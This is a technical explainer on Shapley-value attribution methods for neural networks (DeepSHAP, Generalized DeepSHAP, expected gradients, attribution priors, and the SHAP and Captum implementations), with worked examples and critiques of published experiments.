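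Neither more background data nor a finer treatment of the ReLUs shrinks this gap, because the method never uses the relationship between the features. In a nonlinear network, both errors occur together and can have opposite signs.

The gap is an error if the target is the conditional expectations that Lundberg and Lee used to define SHAP values in 2017. In 2019, Chen, Lundberg and Lee instead derived the version with many references from the marginal (interventional) value function. For that target, the independence step is no longer an approximation, and the only remaining assumption is that the composition is linear.

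### The experiments of 2017

Lundberg and Lee supported SHAP with two comparisons that involved DeepLIFT. In the first, they asked 52 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to divide a prize among three men. The men earn $1 for each question that the best scorer among them answers correctly. The first gets 5 right, the second 4 and the third none, so together they earn $5. The Shapley answer is $3, $2 and $0, as in the calculation above. Lundberg and Lee report only the most common answer, which they found agrees much better with Shapley values than with DeepLIFT or with LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around one prediction.

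A companion question, put to 30 people, compared SHAP with LIME. In it, a sickness score is 5 with only one of fever or cough, 2 with both and 0 with neither. For a patient with both symptoms, the Shapley values split the score of 2 equally by symmetry, giving each symptom 1. The most common answer was again closer to the Shapley values than to LIME's.

These questions test whether people find Shapley values natural in very small games. The prize game is a single maximum, so it involves no composition and none of the resulting error. The NeurIPS reviewer thought the examples favored SHAP and offered one that might not, in which a unit that detects a pattern outputs zero on random noise. A person might say that no pixel mattered, but the Shapley values are positive for pixels that resemble the pattern and negative for the rest.

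The second comparison reused Shrikumar and colleagues' digit network and their test, which removes pixels to turn an 8 into a 3. Across 20 random images, "SHAP" did best, followed by the newer DeepLIFT with RevealCancel and then the original DeepLIFT. Shrikumar and colleagues had used 1,000 images.

The attributions labeled "SHAP" came from Kernel SHAP, a sampling method that works on any model and doesn't use the network's layers. The comparison therefore supports the view that closer estimates of Shapley values lead to better pixel choices, but it doesn't show how closely DeepSHAP approximates those values. The test of that view is also confounded, because the DeepLIFT versions explained a normalized form of the layer before the softmax (the step that turns scores into probabilities), while Kernel SHAP explained the model's output. The network also used strided convolutions, which skip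 positions, instead of max pooling, so the experiment could not have tested the new rule for maxima inside a network.

One reviewer asked for DeepSHAP's computation time, and another asked for more discussion of the trade-off between accuracy and speed. The paper reports how Kernel SHAP's accuracy on decision trees varies with the number of evaluations, but it does not measure how far DeepSHAP's attributions are from exact Shapley values on any network.

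## From one reference input to a background distribution (2018–2022)

In 2019, Hugh Chen, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee replaced DeepSHAP's single mean reference with a background distribution of real inputs. They then extended the method to chains of different models in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, and named the result Generalized DeepSHAP in the 2022 version.

With a background distribution, DeepSHAP estimates marginal Shapley values. The user has to choose which inputs to include in the background and how many, and both choices affect the attributions.

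### Why the mean is the wrong reference

Let the background distribution for function A, $\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2-1)$, consist of two equally likely inputs, (0, 0) and (2, 2). The table lists the attributions for the output at (2, 1) with each of these inputs, and then their mean, as the reference.

| Reference | Output at reference | Exact Shapley values | DeepSHAP (Rescale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.33, 0.67) |
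| (2, 2) | 3 | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Average of the two rows above | 1.5 | (0.75, −0.25) | (0.67, −0.17) |
| Mean input (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The marginal Shapley values are (0.75, −0.25). Using the background mean as the reference gives (1, 0), which is wrong for both features. This happens even though the ReLU stays on between (1, 1) and (2, 1) and DeepSHAP is exact for that reference.

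The totals differ because the output at the mean input is 1, while the mean output is 1.5. The attributions therefore sum to 1 instead of 0.5. Using the mean input also gives the second feature, $x_2$, zero attribution, because its value is 1 in both the input and the mean. But neither background input has that value. Compared with (0, 0), $x_2$ raises the output, and compared with (2, 2) it lowers the output by more, so the two effects do not cancel.

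Averaging the attributions instead of the inputs is correct for any model. Let the background consist of $z^1,\dots,z^m$ with equal weights, and let $v_k(S)=f(x_S;\,z^k_{\bar S})$ be the baseline value function for $z^k$. The marginal value function is the average of the $v_k$. Write $w(S)$ for the fraction in the coalition form of the Shapley value. It depends only on the size of the coalition, so the two sums can change places:

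$$\begin{aligned}\phi_i(v)&=\sum_{S}w(S)\Big[\frac1m\sum_{k}v_k(S\cup\{i\})-\frac1m\sum_kv_k(S)\Big]\\&=\frac1m\sum_k\sum_Sw(S)\big[v_k(S\cup\{i\})-v_k(S)\big]=\frac1m\sum_k\phi_i(v_k).\end{aligned}$$

DeepSHAP can therefore run once for each reference and average the results. The average still contains Rescale's error for each reference, so the table shows (0.67, −0.17) instead of (0.75, −0.25).

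In the proof, all the absent features come from the same background input. Drawing each absent feature from a different input gives a different value function, which treats the features as independent. For function A, this change adds the references (0, 2) and (2, 0), and the Shapley values become (0.875, −0.125).

A mean reference is correct only if the output at the average of the mixed inputs equals the average of their outputs, as in a linear model. In a linear model, it also has an advantage over a reference of zero. With a zero reference, recoding gender changed its attribution in the example by Chen and colleagues. With a mean reference, the attribution stays the same because the mean changes along with the code. However, the mean of a gender code never occurs in the data, and nothing in training determines how a nonlinear network should respond to it.

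### Rescale across a chain of models

Many prediction systems feed one model's outputs into another. Generalized DeepSHAP handles a chain $h_1,\dots,h_k$ in which each model may be linear, an ensemble of decision trees, or a neural network. Let $f_i$ be the outputs after the first $i$ models, and let $\hat\phi_{ab}(h_i)$ be the part of the change in output $b$ of model $h_i$ that belongs to its input $a$. For one reference $x'$, the *generalized rescale rule* starts with the attributions of the last model, $\psi^k=\hat\phi(h_k)$, and works backwards:

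$$\psi^i_a=\sum_b\hat\phi_{ab}(h_i)\,\frac{\psi^{i+1}_b}{f_{i,b}(x)-f_{i,b}(x')}.$$

The fraction is a multiplier, the credit per unit of change in an intermediate output. The $\hat\phi$ are exact baseline Shapley values for linear and tree models, and Rescale's attributions for neural networks. Any other attribution method that satisfies efficiency could replace them. Summing $\hat\phi_{ab}(h_i)$ over the inputs $a$ gives the total change in output $b$, which cancels the denominator. The attributions at every stage therefore sum to the same total. In the earlier example of a bank and a credit agency, this lets each institution explain its own model and pass the attributions on.

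When an intermediate output has the same value for the input and the reference, the rule sets the fraction to zero, which can erase real effects. Suppose a better payment history adds 20 points to an applicant's credit score and higher debt takes 20 away, so the score equals the reference applicant's. If the bank's model adds 0.2 percentage points per point of score, the Shapley values are +4 for payment history and −4 for debt, but the rule gives both 0. The paper's proof that the rule is exact for chains of linear models needs an exception for this case. Exact ties are unlikely when scores are continuous but more likely when the score comes from a few decision trees, which can produce only a limited number of values. Within a neural network, DeepLIFT avoids the problem by using the ordinary derivative when the change is close to zero.

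The last function in the chain can also be the model's *loss*, the penalty for a wrong prediction. Chen, Lundberg and Lee trained a tree model of mortality on US health surveys from 1999 to 2008 and tested it on surveys from 2009 to 2014. In the last two survey cycles, they changed body weight from kilograms to pounds to imitate a data error. Attributions for the predictions kept much the same overall shape, but the error was visible in attributions for the loss, though only among people who had died. For the others, the model treated a higher weight as protective, so the error made its correct predictions more confident.

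A further rule, the *group rescale rule*, adds up attributions within groups of features, such as genes in the same biological pathway. It puts features that belong to no group into a residual group. Because groups can overlap, it then scales all the group sums to restore the original total. If three genes have attributions of 3, 2 and 1, and the middle one belongs to two pathways, the pathway sums are 5 and 3. They add up to 8 instead of 6, so the rule multiplies both by 6/8. The formula in the paper has this ratio upside down. The factor can become very large when positive and negative group sums nearly cancel.

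The results are also not the Shapley values of a game in which the groups are the players. For the product $abc$, where each factor goes from 0 to 1, the separate values of $a$ and $b$ sum to 2/3, but $a$ and $b$ would receive 1/2 as a single player.

The paper applied the group rule to models that predict Alzheimer's disease and breast cancer stage from gene expression, and found earlier biological studies that support several of the top-ranked genes and pathways. This support is evidence about the models and the attributions together, so it does not test the attributions alone. The main text describes the models as neural networks, but the preprint's appendix describes them as boosted trees, so it is unclear whether the evidence involves neural networks.

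### Rescale and RevealCancel as ways of grouping features

Chen, Lundberg and Lee also interpreted both of DeepLIFT's rules as *k-partition approximations* of Shapley values. For a unit that applies a nonlinearity to a weighted sum, a k-partition approximation divides the inputs into $k$ groups, computes each group's exact Shapley value as if the group were one player, and splits that value among the group's members in proportion to their contributions to the sum.

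Rescale puts all the inputs into one group. RevealCancel uses two, one for contributions above zero and one for the rest. With as many groups as inputs, the result is exact for that unit, but each extra group doubles the number of evaluations.

More groups do not always give a better answer. One counterexample is $\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ at the input (3, 2, 1), with a reference of zero.

| Groups | Attributions |
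|---|---|
| All three together (Rescale) | (2, 1.33, 0.67) |
| $x_1$ alone; $x_2$ with $x_3$ | (2, 1.33, 0.67) |
| $x_1$ with $x_2$; $x_3$ alone | (2.1, 1.4, 0.5) |
| Each feature alone (exact) | (2.17, 1.17, 0.67) |

Splitting the contributions at a threshold can produce only the two divisions in the middle rows. One gives the same answer as Rescale, and the other has a larger total error. Two groups had a smaller average error in the paper's earlier tests on a single neuron, but this doesn't guarantee an improvement for a particular prediction. The interpretation also covers only one unit at a time, not the error from combining layers.

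### Choosing what to compare with

To show the effect of a single reference, Chen, Lundberg and Lee trained a convolutional network to 75.56 percent test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. They explained the network's predictions for three photographs of black objects (a plane, a horse and an ostrich), once with an all-black reference and once with 1,000 random training images. They then grouped the pixels into ten brightness levels and summed the absolute attributions in each.

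Dark pixels made up the objects but received little attribution with the black reference. A pixel that is black in both the input and the reference does not change, so its attribution is always zero. When the 1,000 images were used instead, dark pixels received a large share of the attribution.

The paper calls this bias, but the exact baseline Shapley value of such a pixel is also zero, so this is not estimator bias. The same pattern appeared with integrated gradients and with IME, an unbiased estimator that samples feature orderings. A more accurate algorithm would therefore not have explained why the black pixels mattered.

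A second experiment used two backgrounds to explain a model's prediction for a 74-year-old man. The model, a network with four hidden layers, used US health survey data to predict death within 15 years, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.872 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Age and gender dominated the explanation when the background was 1,000 people drawn from the whole training set. When the background was changed to 1,000 men over 60, gender received no attribution because it was the same in every comparison, age received less, and physical activity received much more.

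The preprint and the published paper explain the change in physical activity differently. According to the preprint, the man's activity stands out more among older people because they are less active than the general population. The published version suggests that exercise may extend active life more at older ages. The attributions alone cannot distinguish between an effect of the comparison group and an interaction between exercise and age.

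Both sets of attributions are legitimate. One compares the man with the population and the other with his peers, which is closer to what an epidemiologist would usually ask. To select such peers automatically, Chen, Lundberg and Lee cluster the training data by features that a person cannot change, such as age and gender, and use the explained person's cluster as the background. This may also produce fewer implausible mixtures, such as a 74-year-old with the blood tests of a 25-year-old.

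Tabular data rarely has a single neutral reference. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that the choice among zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the attributions.

### What ablation tests measure

An *ablation test* ranks features by attribution, replaces the highest-ranked ones with stand-in values, and records how much the output changes. If the features with the largest positive attributions support the prediction, replacing them should lower it quickly.

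Chen, Lundberg and Lee used such tests to compare Generalized DeepSHAP with IME, Kernel SHAP and LIME, which need only a model's inputs and outputs.

| Explained model | Features replaced | Ablation result for Generalized DeepSHAP | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network feeding boosted trees, recognizing handwritten zeros | top 10% of pixels | similar to IME, better than Kernel SHAP and LIME | about 10 times faster than the other methods |
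| Loss of a boosted-tree mortality model | one feature after another | best for negative attributions, close to the best for positive ones | about 100 times faster than the other methods |
| Simulated fraud and credit scores feeding a bank's model | top 5 of 22 features | close to IME and Kernel SHAP, much better than LIME | several orders of magnitude faster than IME and Kernel SHAP, about 10 times faster than LIME |

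DeepSHAP's speed advantage is large, but its size depends on how long the sampling methods run. For the handwritten digits, each sampling method used 100,000 samples per explanation. Kernel SHAP and IME estimate the same Shapley values, yet some of their attributions looked different, so at least one method was inaccurate. According to the preprint, the default settings in Kernel SHAP's software may be responsible. DeepSHAP's better result than Kernel SHAP on this test is therefore weak evidence that its attributions are close to the Shapley values.

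An ablation test could not have measured that distance, because it uses only the order of the attributions. All the methods in the earlier comparison rank $x_1$ first on functions A and B, so they produce the same ablation curve, even though their attributions to $x_1$ in function B range from 3 to 6.

Exact Shapley values can even score worse than an incorrect method on an ablation test. For example, $4\max(x_1,x_2)+x_3$ at (1, 1, 1) with a reference of zero has Shapley values (2, 2, 1), so a test that replaces one feature would choose $x_1$ or $x_2$. The output would stay at 5, because the other input keeps the maximum at 1. If an incorrect method ranked $x_3$ first, the output would fall to 4 and that method would get a better score. This happens because Shapley values average over all coalitions, while an ablation test follows one sequence that starts from the complete input.

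The values used to replace removed features also affect ablation results. In the mortality experiment, attributions computed with a background of older men did substantially better than those computed with a general-population background in an ablation test on 1,137 older men. But the test replaced features with the older men's mean, which is close to the comparison those attributions describe. The result shows that the attributions are suited to comparing an older man with other older men, but it doesn't establish that older men are the correct background for every purpose.

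Ablation tests are still useful because they can reveal attributions that miss what a network depends on, and they work on models too large for exact Shapley values. Chen, Lundberg and Lee recommend their method for debugging and for finding leads for further scientific study. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest running an unbiased method to completion or using an interpretable model, where either is feasible.

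### How many background inputs

The amount of computation in DeepSHAP grows in proportion to the number of references. According to the SHAP library's documentation, 100 background samples give a good estimate and 1,000 give a very good one, but using the whole training set requires an unreasonable amount of computation. Chen, Lundberg and Lee also found that 1,000 references gave consistent attributions.

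In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022), Yuan, Liu and colleagues tested this advice on hospital records. They trained a network with two hidden layers to predict deaths among 44,918 intensive-care admissions, then explained its predictions for 13,476 of them with DeepExplainer, the SHAP library's implementation of DeepSHAP. For each background size from 100 to 1,000, they drew 100 random backgrounds and recomputed all the explanations with each.

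The variance of the attributions fell as the background grew. For age, the sum of the variances over all patients was 153 with 100 background samples, 22 with 500 and 11 with 1,000. Across the 21 variables, the median reduction from 100 to 1,000 samples was about 13-fold, compared with the tenfold reduction expected in theory for independent samples. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, which would be only about threefold here, and the SHAP documentation mistakenly gives this rate for the variance.

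Yuan and colleagues also ranked the variables by their total absolute attribution over all patients. They divided each ranking into quarters and compared every pair of repetitions using the Jaccard index and BLEU, a score adapted from machine translation. The Jaccard index measures whether the same variables fall into the same quarter, and BLEU measures whether the same variables appear next to each other in the same order. Both equal 1 for identical rankings.

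| Background samples | Same quarter (Jaccard) | Same order (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.868 | 0.432 |
| 500 | 0.904 | 0.557 |
| 1,000 | 0.924 | 0.644 |

The rough grouping was fairly stable even with 100 samples, but the exact order was unstable even with 1,000. The BLEU score also makes agreement look stronger than it is, because it takes a fourth root. A quarter in which only half the neighboring pairs match still scores 0.84.

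The top and bottom quarters of the ranking were more stable than the middle ones. The test itself may explain part of this difference, because a variable can leave the top or bottom quarter in only one direction but can leave a middle quarter in two. A single run is not enough to support a claim that one variable ranks eighth and another ninth. The study covers one dataset and one small network, so its numbers do not give a general rule for choosing the background size.

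Chen and colleagues suggest choosing a small background by clustering, so that it covers the data better than a few random draws. But if the cluster centers themselves serve as references, each center is still an average and has the same problem as the mean reference, on a smaller scale.

The earlier description of DeepSHAP as a method without variance assumes a fixed background, so it does not contradict the randomness that Yuan and colleagues measured. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates three sources of randomness in SHAP explanations: sampling coalitions, filling in absent features from the background, and training the model. DeepSHAP does not sample coalitions, but a new background sample or a newly trained network can still change its attributions.

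### Three separate errors

A DeepSHAP attribution can be wrong because the value function does not match the user's question, the method replaces the network with a linear approximation, or the background sample is too small. Function A shows all three problems. If the user wants the marginal Shapley values for references drawn equally often from (0, 0) and (2, 2), the correct attribution is (0.75, −0.25).

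| Source of error | Error in the attributions to $x_1$, $x_2$ | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Value function: the mean input replaces the distribution | +0.25, +0.25 | choosing the intended value function |
| Linear approximation: Rescale replaces the exact solution | −0.083, +0.083 | a more accurate solution for each reference |
| Sampling: 100 random draws replace the full distribution | typically ±0.067, ±0.083 | more draws |

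With 100 draws, the typical sampling error for $x_2$ is as large as the error from Rescale. With 1,000 draws, the sampling error falls to 0.026 but the error from Rescale stays the same, so enlarging the background further mostly reduces the variation between runs.

Checking efficiency reveals none of these errors, because efficiency holds for any references the user supplies. Repeating the calculation with a new background sample exposes the sampling error. Comparing the results with those from a long run of an unbiased sampling method, using the same references, exposes the error from the linear approximation. Neither check can detect an unsuitable value function, because both take the value function as given. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend that analyses based on Shapley values report the type of Shapley value, the background distribution and the estimation method.

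## Expected gradients (from 2019)

Integrated gradients depends on the choice of reference input, and averaging it over a background distribution avoids relying on just one. Computing this average directly is slow because, even with only 20 gradient evaluations per reference, a background of 1,000 inputs would need 20,000 evaluations to explain one prediction. *Expected gradients* estimates the same average by sampling references and points on the path together. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to make attributions fast enough to compute at every training step.

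### Two averages in one

Averaging integrated gradients over a background distribution $D$ gives

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}\left[(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha\right].$$

An integral from 0 to 1 equals an average over a position $\alpha$ drawn uniformly from that interval. The integral can therefore become part of the expectation:

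$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x_i')\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\right].$$

This form leads directly to a sampling algorithm:

1. Draw a reference $x'$ from the background and a position $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the output at the point $x'+\alpha(x-x')$.
3. Multiply each component of the gradient by that feature's change, $x_i-x_i'$.
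4. Repeat $N$ times and average the results.

Each draw takes one forward and one backward pass, which together provide a term for every feature.

Using a new reference for every draw also gives the lowest variance for a fixed number of gradient evaluations. Let $V_r$ be the variance of a feature's integrated gradient between references, and $V_p$ the average variance between points on the same line. If each randomly drawn reference gets $M$ random points, $N$ evaluations give an estimate with variance $(MV_r+V_p)/N$, which is smallest when $M=1$.

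For function A, $\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2-1)$, suppose the input is (2, 1) and the references (0, 0) and (2, 2) are equally likely. For the attribution to $x_1$, the variance between references and the average variance along the path from a reference are both 4/9. With 200 evaluations, drawing four references and sampling 50 random points on the path from each gives a typical error of 0.34. Drawing a new reference for each evaluation reduces the error to 0.07.

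### What more samples can and cannot fix

For function A, a single draw has only three possible results.

| Reference | Position | Probability | Terms for $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | $\alpha<1/3$, ReLU off | 1/6 | (0, 0) |
| (0, 0) | $\alpha>1/3$, ReLU on | 1/3 | (2, 1) |
| (2, 2) | any, ReLU on | 1/2 | (0, −1) |

Expected gradients converges to their average, (0.67, −0.17), as the number of samples grows. The marginal Shapley values are (0.75, −0.25), so even in this limit $x_1$ receives 0.083 too little and $x_2$ receives 0.083 too much.

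The sampling error, in contrast, shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, $N$. If $s_i$ is the standard deviation of a single draw for feature $i$, the standard error is $s_i/\sqrt N$. In this example $s_1$ is 0.94 and $s_2$ is 0.90, so the standard errors are about 0.09 after 100 draws and 0.009 after 10,000. For $x_1$, the sampling error equals the bias at 128 draws and is smaller than the bias with more draws.

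In general, expected gradients converges to the background average of Aumann–Shapley values, not of baseline Shapley values. Writing $\phi_i(x,x')$ for the baseline Shapley value with reference $x'$, the error that remains after unlimited sampling is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x')-\phi_i(x,x')\big].$$

This is zero for quadratic and multilinear functions, because integrated gradients is exact for every reference there. For other functions, the errors for different references may partly cancel. With $x_1^2x_2$, for example, the error in the attribution to $x_1$ is $\Delta_1^2\Delta_2/6$ for each reference, where $\Delta_i=x_i-x_i'$. The error changes sign with $\Delta_2$, so errors from references with a higher $x_2$ than the input offset errors from references with a lower one. If the input's $x_2$ is higher than that of every reference, the errors don't cancel. An average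 error measured over typical inputs could therefore understate the error for unusual ones.

Efficiency also holds only in the limit of many draws. The attributions should sum to the output minus the average background output, which is 0.5 in this example, but those from a single draw sum to 0, 3 or −1. The discrepancy is a convenient sign of sampling error, although errors in different features can cancel.

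The number of draws needed depends on the model and on what the attributions are for. Erion and colleagues found that attributions on a synthetic dataset with 60 features changed little after 100 to 200 draws. This was probably an easy case, because the target was a linear function of the features, and a network that learns such a function has nearly constant gradients. A later study of house prices, discussed below, used 50,000 draws to establish which features ranked above others.

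### Why averaged Rescale sometimes gives the same answer

DeepSHAP with the Rescale rule also gave (0.67, −0.17) for function A with these two references, because Rescale and integrated gradients give the same attributions on a single ReLU. The two methods' averages can differ in networks with several layers.

Function B, $\mathrm{relu}(2\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1-1)-x_2)$, shows the difference at the input (3, 1), with (0, 0) and (3, 3) as equally likely references.

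| Method | Reference (0, 0) | Reference (3, 3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | (3.5, −0.5) | (0, 2) | (1.75, 0.75) |
| Expected gradients, in the limit | (3.6, −0.6) | (0, 2) | (1.8, 0.7) |
| DeepSHAP (Rescale) | (4, −1) | (0, 2) | (2, 0.5) |

All three methods agree for the reference (3, 3), because only $x_2$ changes. For the reference (0, 0), Rescale multiplies the average slopes of the inner ReLU (2/3) and the outer ReLU (1), which gives 2/3.

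Integrated gradients multiplies the slopes at each point on the line and averages the products. Near the reference, the inner ReLU is off while $x_2$ is already rising, so the sum entering the outer ReLU falls below zero before it rises to 3. Both ReLUs are on for only the last 60 percent of the line, so the average product is 0.6 and $x_1$ receives $3\times2\times0.6=3.6$ instead of 4.

Expected gradients is closer to the Shapley values here, but not in general. Unlike DeepSHAP, it is implementation invariant, a property it inherits from integrated gradients.

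### Penalizing attributions during training

The main purpose of expected gradients was to influence what a network learns. An *attribution prior* is a penalty that expresses a belief about what the attributions should look like. If $\Phi(\theta)$ denotes the attributions of a network with weights $\theta$, training minimizes

$$\mathcal L(\theta)+\lambda\,\Omega\big(\Phi(\theta)\big),$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the usual prediction loss, $\Omega$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Andrew Ross and colleagues had already penalized the gradients of features that a person had marked as irrelevant. Erion and colleagues wanted penalties on relationships between features, so that nobody had to specify a target value for each one. They also wanted to avoid penalizing plain gradients, which can be zero for an important feature when the network is saturated.

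Integrated gradients, a natural alternative, requires many gradient evaluations for every training example. Erion and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which it made training up to 30 times slower. With expected gradients, they could use as few as one draw per example at each training step. Other examples in the same batch serve as references, so the method needs no additional data loading.

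Erion and colleagues justify using a single draw in the same way as training on small batches. Each step uses a noisy estimate, but over many steps the noise averages out and the whole training set contributes references. This reasoning is exact only if the penalty is linear in the attributions, and their penalties were not. Suppose the true attributions of two neighboring pixels are both 0, but single draws independently give +1 or −1 with equal probability. The absolute difference between the draws then averages 1, although the true difference is 0. Training with one draw therefore also penalizes variation that would disappear with more sampling. The resulting network may still be useful, but this training does not quite optimize the stated objective. They used one draw in their image experiments, 10 for gene expression and 100 for the health data.

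**Images.** The penalty for images was the total difference between the attributions of neighboring pixels. A network could reduce this penalty by shrinking all its attributions, so Erion and colleagues first divided them by their standard deviation. They trained networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, then tested them on noisy images. When they allowed accuracy to fall by up to 10 percent, the CIFAR-10 network was more than twice as accurate as an ordinary network at high noise. Its accuracy on clean images fell from 93 to 85 percent. Penalizing plain gradients in the same way did not produce this robustness.

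The advantage was less clear when accuracy could fall by only 1 percent. Under this limit, the CIFAR-10 network scored 92.5 percent on clean images. It was slightly more robust than the ordinary network, but so was a network trained with a penalty on plain gradients. The two penalties also performed similarly on handwritten digits under the same limit. These results show that smoother attributions can accompany robustness to noise, but the benefit of expected gradients over plain gradients depended on how far accuracy was allowed to fall.

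**Gene expression.** The second experiment predicted how strongly drugs would affect cancer cells from patients with acute myeloid leukemia. The data contained 30,816 combinations of patient and drug, from 218 patients and 145 drugs. The penalty encouraged genes that interact biologically to have similar average absolute attributions. If $\bar\phi_i$ is this average for gene $i$ and $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the interaction between two genes, the penalty is

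$$\Omega=\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}(\bar\phi_i-\bar\phi_j)^2.$$

Across ten training runs per method, networks with the penalty predicted the responses of new patients significantly better than ordinary networks ($p=0.002$). Replacing the biological graph with a random one removed the improvement, as did applying the penalty to plain gradients. Extra training without a penalty made no difference. These controls are good evidence that the biological information improved the predictions and that the choice of attribution method mattered.

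The most important genes in the penalized network were also associated with 155 known biological pathways, compared with two for the ordinary network. This is weaker evidence because the penalty is designed to spread credit among interacting genes, and Erion and colleagues acknowledge that they expected this result.

**Health records.** The third experiment predicted ten-year survival from 35 medical variables in a survey of 13,000 people. To simulate a shortage of data, Erion and colleagues trained each network on only 100 people, chose its settings using another 100, and tested it on the rest. They repeated this 200 times. The penalty was lower when the attributions had a higher Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is highest when one feature has all the attribution.

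The resulting networks were more accurate and relied on fewer features than networks trained with standard weight penalties ($p<10^{-4}$ for each comparison in the main results). Applying the Gini penalty to plain gradients gave less accurate networks, as did penalizing the total size of the expected gradients instead of rewarding inequality among them.

Erion and colleagues also found that expected gradients was faster and used less memory than a rival method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization, when they trained the full image network with both. They were responding to the rival method's developers, who had left expected gradients out of a skin-cancer experiment because they said it was too slow and used too much memory. The rival method had appeared faster because its developers kept most of the network fixed and computed part of the explanation in advance. It remains efficient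 for computing attributions for only a few groups of features.

Neither the three training experiments nor a separate set of ablation tests on the synthetic data required expected gradients to be close to Shapley values. In the ablation tests, expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of 18 measures, but most of the margins were small, and the 17 wins are not independent because the measures were variations on the same procedure.

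### Two explanations of equally good networks

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial order*, studied how much attributions vary between networks that predict about equally well. They trained around 1,000 networks on each of two datasets, changing only the random choices in training, and kept those more accurate than a random forest. They computed attributions with sampled Shapley values and with a method they call integrated gradients, although its formula is that of expected gradients.

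For the house-price data, Laberge and colleagues used expected gradients to explain why 1,115 networks gave a high price to the most expensive house in the test set. With the training data as the background and 50,000 draws, the attributions summed to within 0.5 percent of the correct total for every network. They put a confidence interval around each attribution and ranked one feature above another only if their intervals did not overlap. Comparing all pairs of 20 features creates many opportunities for error, so they used intervals of about 4.7 standard errors on each side instead of the usual 2.

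Only 34 of the 190 pairs of features had the same order in all the networks. The area of the first floor ranked first in every network. The lack of a second floor ranked third on average, with an attribution of −$17,324, but no other feature ranked below it in every network. More draws can't resolve these disagreements, because they come from differences between the networks.

In a similar experiment with sampled Shapley values, 988 networks that predicted bicycle rentals agreed on 4 of 21 pairs. The two experiments used different datasets and backgrounds, so the proportions don't show which method is more stable. Laberge and colleagues compared the methods more directly. For 20 networks per dataset, they measured how much the predictions differed at the artificial inputs that each method uses and at real inputs.

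| Artificial inputs | Bicycle rentals | House prices |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtures (Shapley values) | 0.631 | 0.610 |
| Points on lines (expected gradients) | 0.756 | 0.418 |

Each number is the probability that the networks disagree more at a random artificial input than at a random real one, so 0.5 means no difference. For bicycle rentals, the networks disagreed more on the lines than on the mixtures, probably because hours, weekdays and months are whole numbers, and mixtures keep them whole. For house prices, the networks agreed more on the lines than on the real data.

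Mixtures are therefore not always the safer choice for tabular data. But networks that make similar predictions can still get different attributions, as the house-price networks did. Expected gradients depends on the networks' slopes, which can differ even when their predictions are close.

### Differences between bank forecasts

Banks forecast their credit losses for stress tests and financial statements. When a new forecast differs from the previous one, risk managers want to know how much of the change comes from the loan portfolio, the economic scenario, the models or other inputs. They often replace the old inputs with the new ones one at a time, but the amount attributed to each input then depends on the order. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, compare several ways to remove this dependence, including expected gradients, which they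 call Gradient SHAP.

The first difficulty is the choice of background. A risk manager wants attributions that add up to the difference between two particular forecasts, but those from expected gradients add up to the difference between the new forecast and the average forecast over the background. If function A were the forecasting system and the inputs changed from (0, 0) to (2, 1), the forecast would rise by 2. With (0, 0) and (2, 2) as the background, the attributions would sum to only 0.5. They would sum to 2 if the old inputs were the only reference, but then the method would just be a random estimate of integrated gradients.

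Many of the inputs are also unsuitable for gradients. Risk models often sort continuous quantities into bands. Suppose a model predicts losses of 1 percent when unemployment is below 5 percent and 3 percent when it is higher. If unemployment rises from 4 to 6 percent, predicted losses rise by two percentage points, but the gradient is zero everywhere except at the boundary. Expected gradients would attribute none of the increase to unemployment, while the Shapley value would attribute all of it. Other changes, such as a new version of a model's code or a portfolio with different loans, have no meaningful halfway point.

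Mei and Lin suggest using gradients for the continuous inputs and Shapley values for the rest, or replacing the system with a differentiable approximation. They prefer exact Shapley values when there are only a few blocks of inputs. Five blocks require at most 30 additional forecasts, and the system must be able to run with every mixture of old and new inputs. They compare the methods' formulas and requirements but take no measurements from an actual forecasting system, so their comparison doesn't show how much the attributions would differ in practice.

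## DeepExplainer, GradientExplainer and Captum in use

Most people who compute these attributions use one of two open-source Python libraries. The SHAP library, which grew out of Lundberg and Lee's work, includes DeepExplainer for DeepSHAP and GradientExplainer for expected gradients. Captum, Meta's library for PyTorch models, has counterparts called DeepLiftShap and GradientShap. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) presents a similar toolbox for R users that accepts models from several R packages.

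DeepExplainer and DeepLiftShap need a rule for every nonlinear operation in a network, so their attributions depend on which operations have rules and on how the model is coded. Two versions of a model that make identical predictions can get different attributions.

### Replacing the derivatives

Both programs reuse the gradient calculation that deep-learning libraries provide for training. Captum puts the input and its reference into one batch and runs the network on both. During the backward pass, it replaces the derivative of each activation function with Rescale's multiplier, unless the values entering that function for the input and the reference differ by less than $10^{-10}$.

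In PyTorch, a program can attach a function called a hook to a layer to change the gradient that leaves the layer. For TensorFlow models, SHAP instead overrides the routine that records operations for the gradient calculation. It adds the prefix "shap_" to each operation's name, so that TensorFlow looks up SHAP's gradient rule instead of its own. The inputs to table lookups are integers, which TensorFlow would drop from the gradient calculation, so SHAP temporarily labels them as floating-point numbers.

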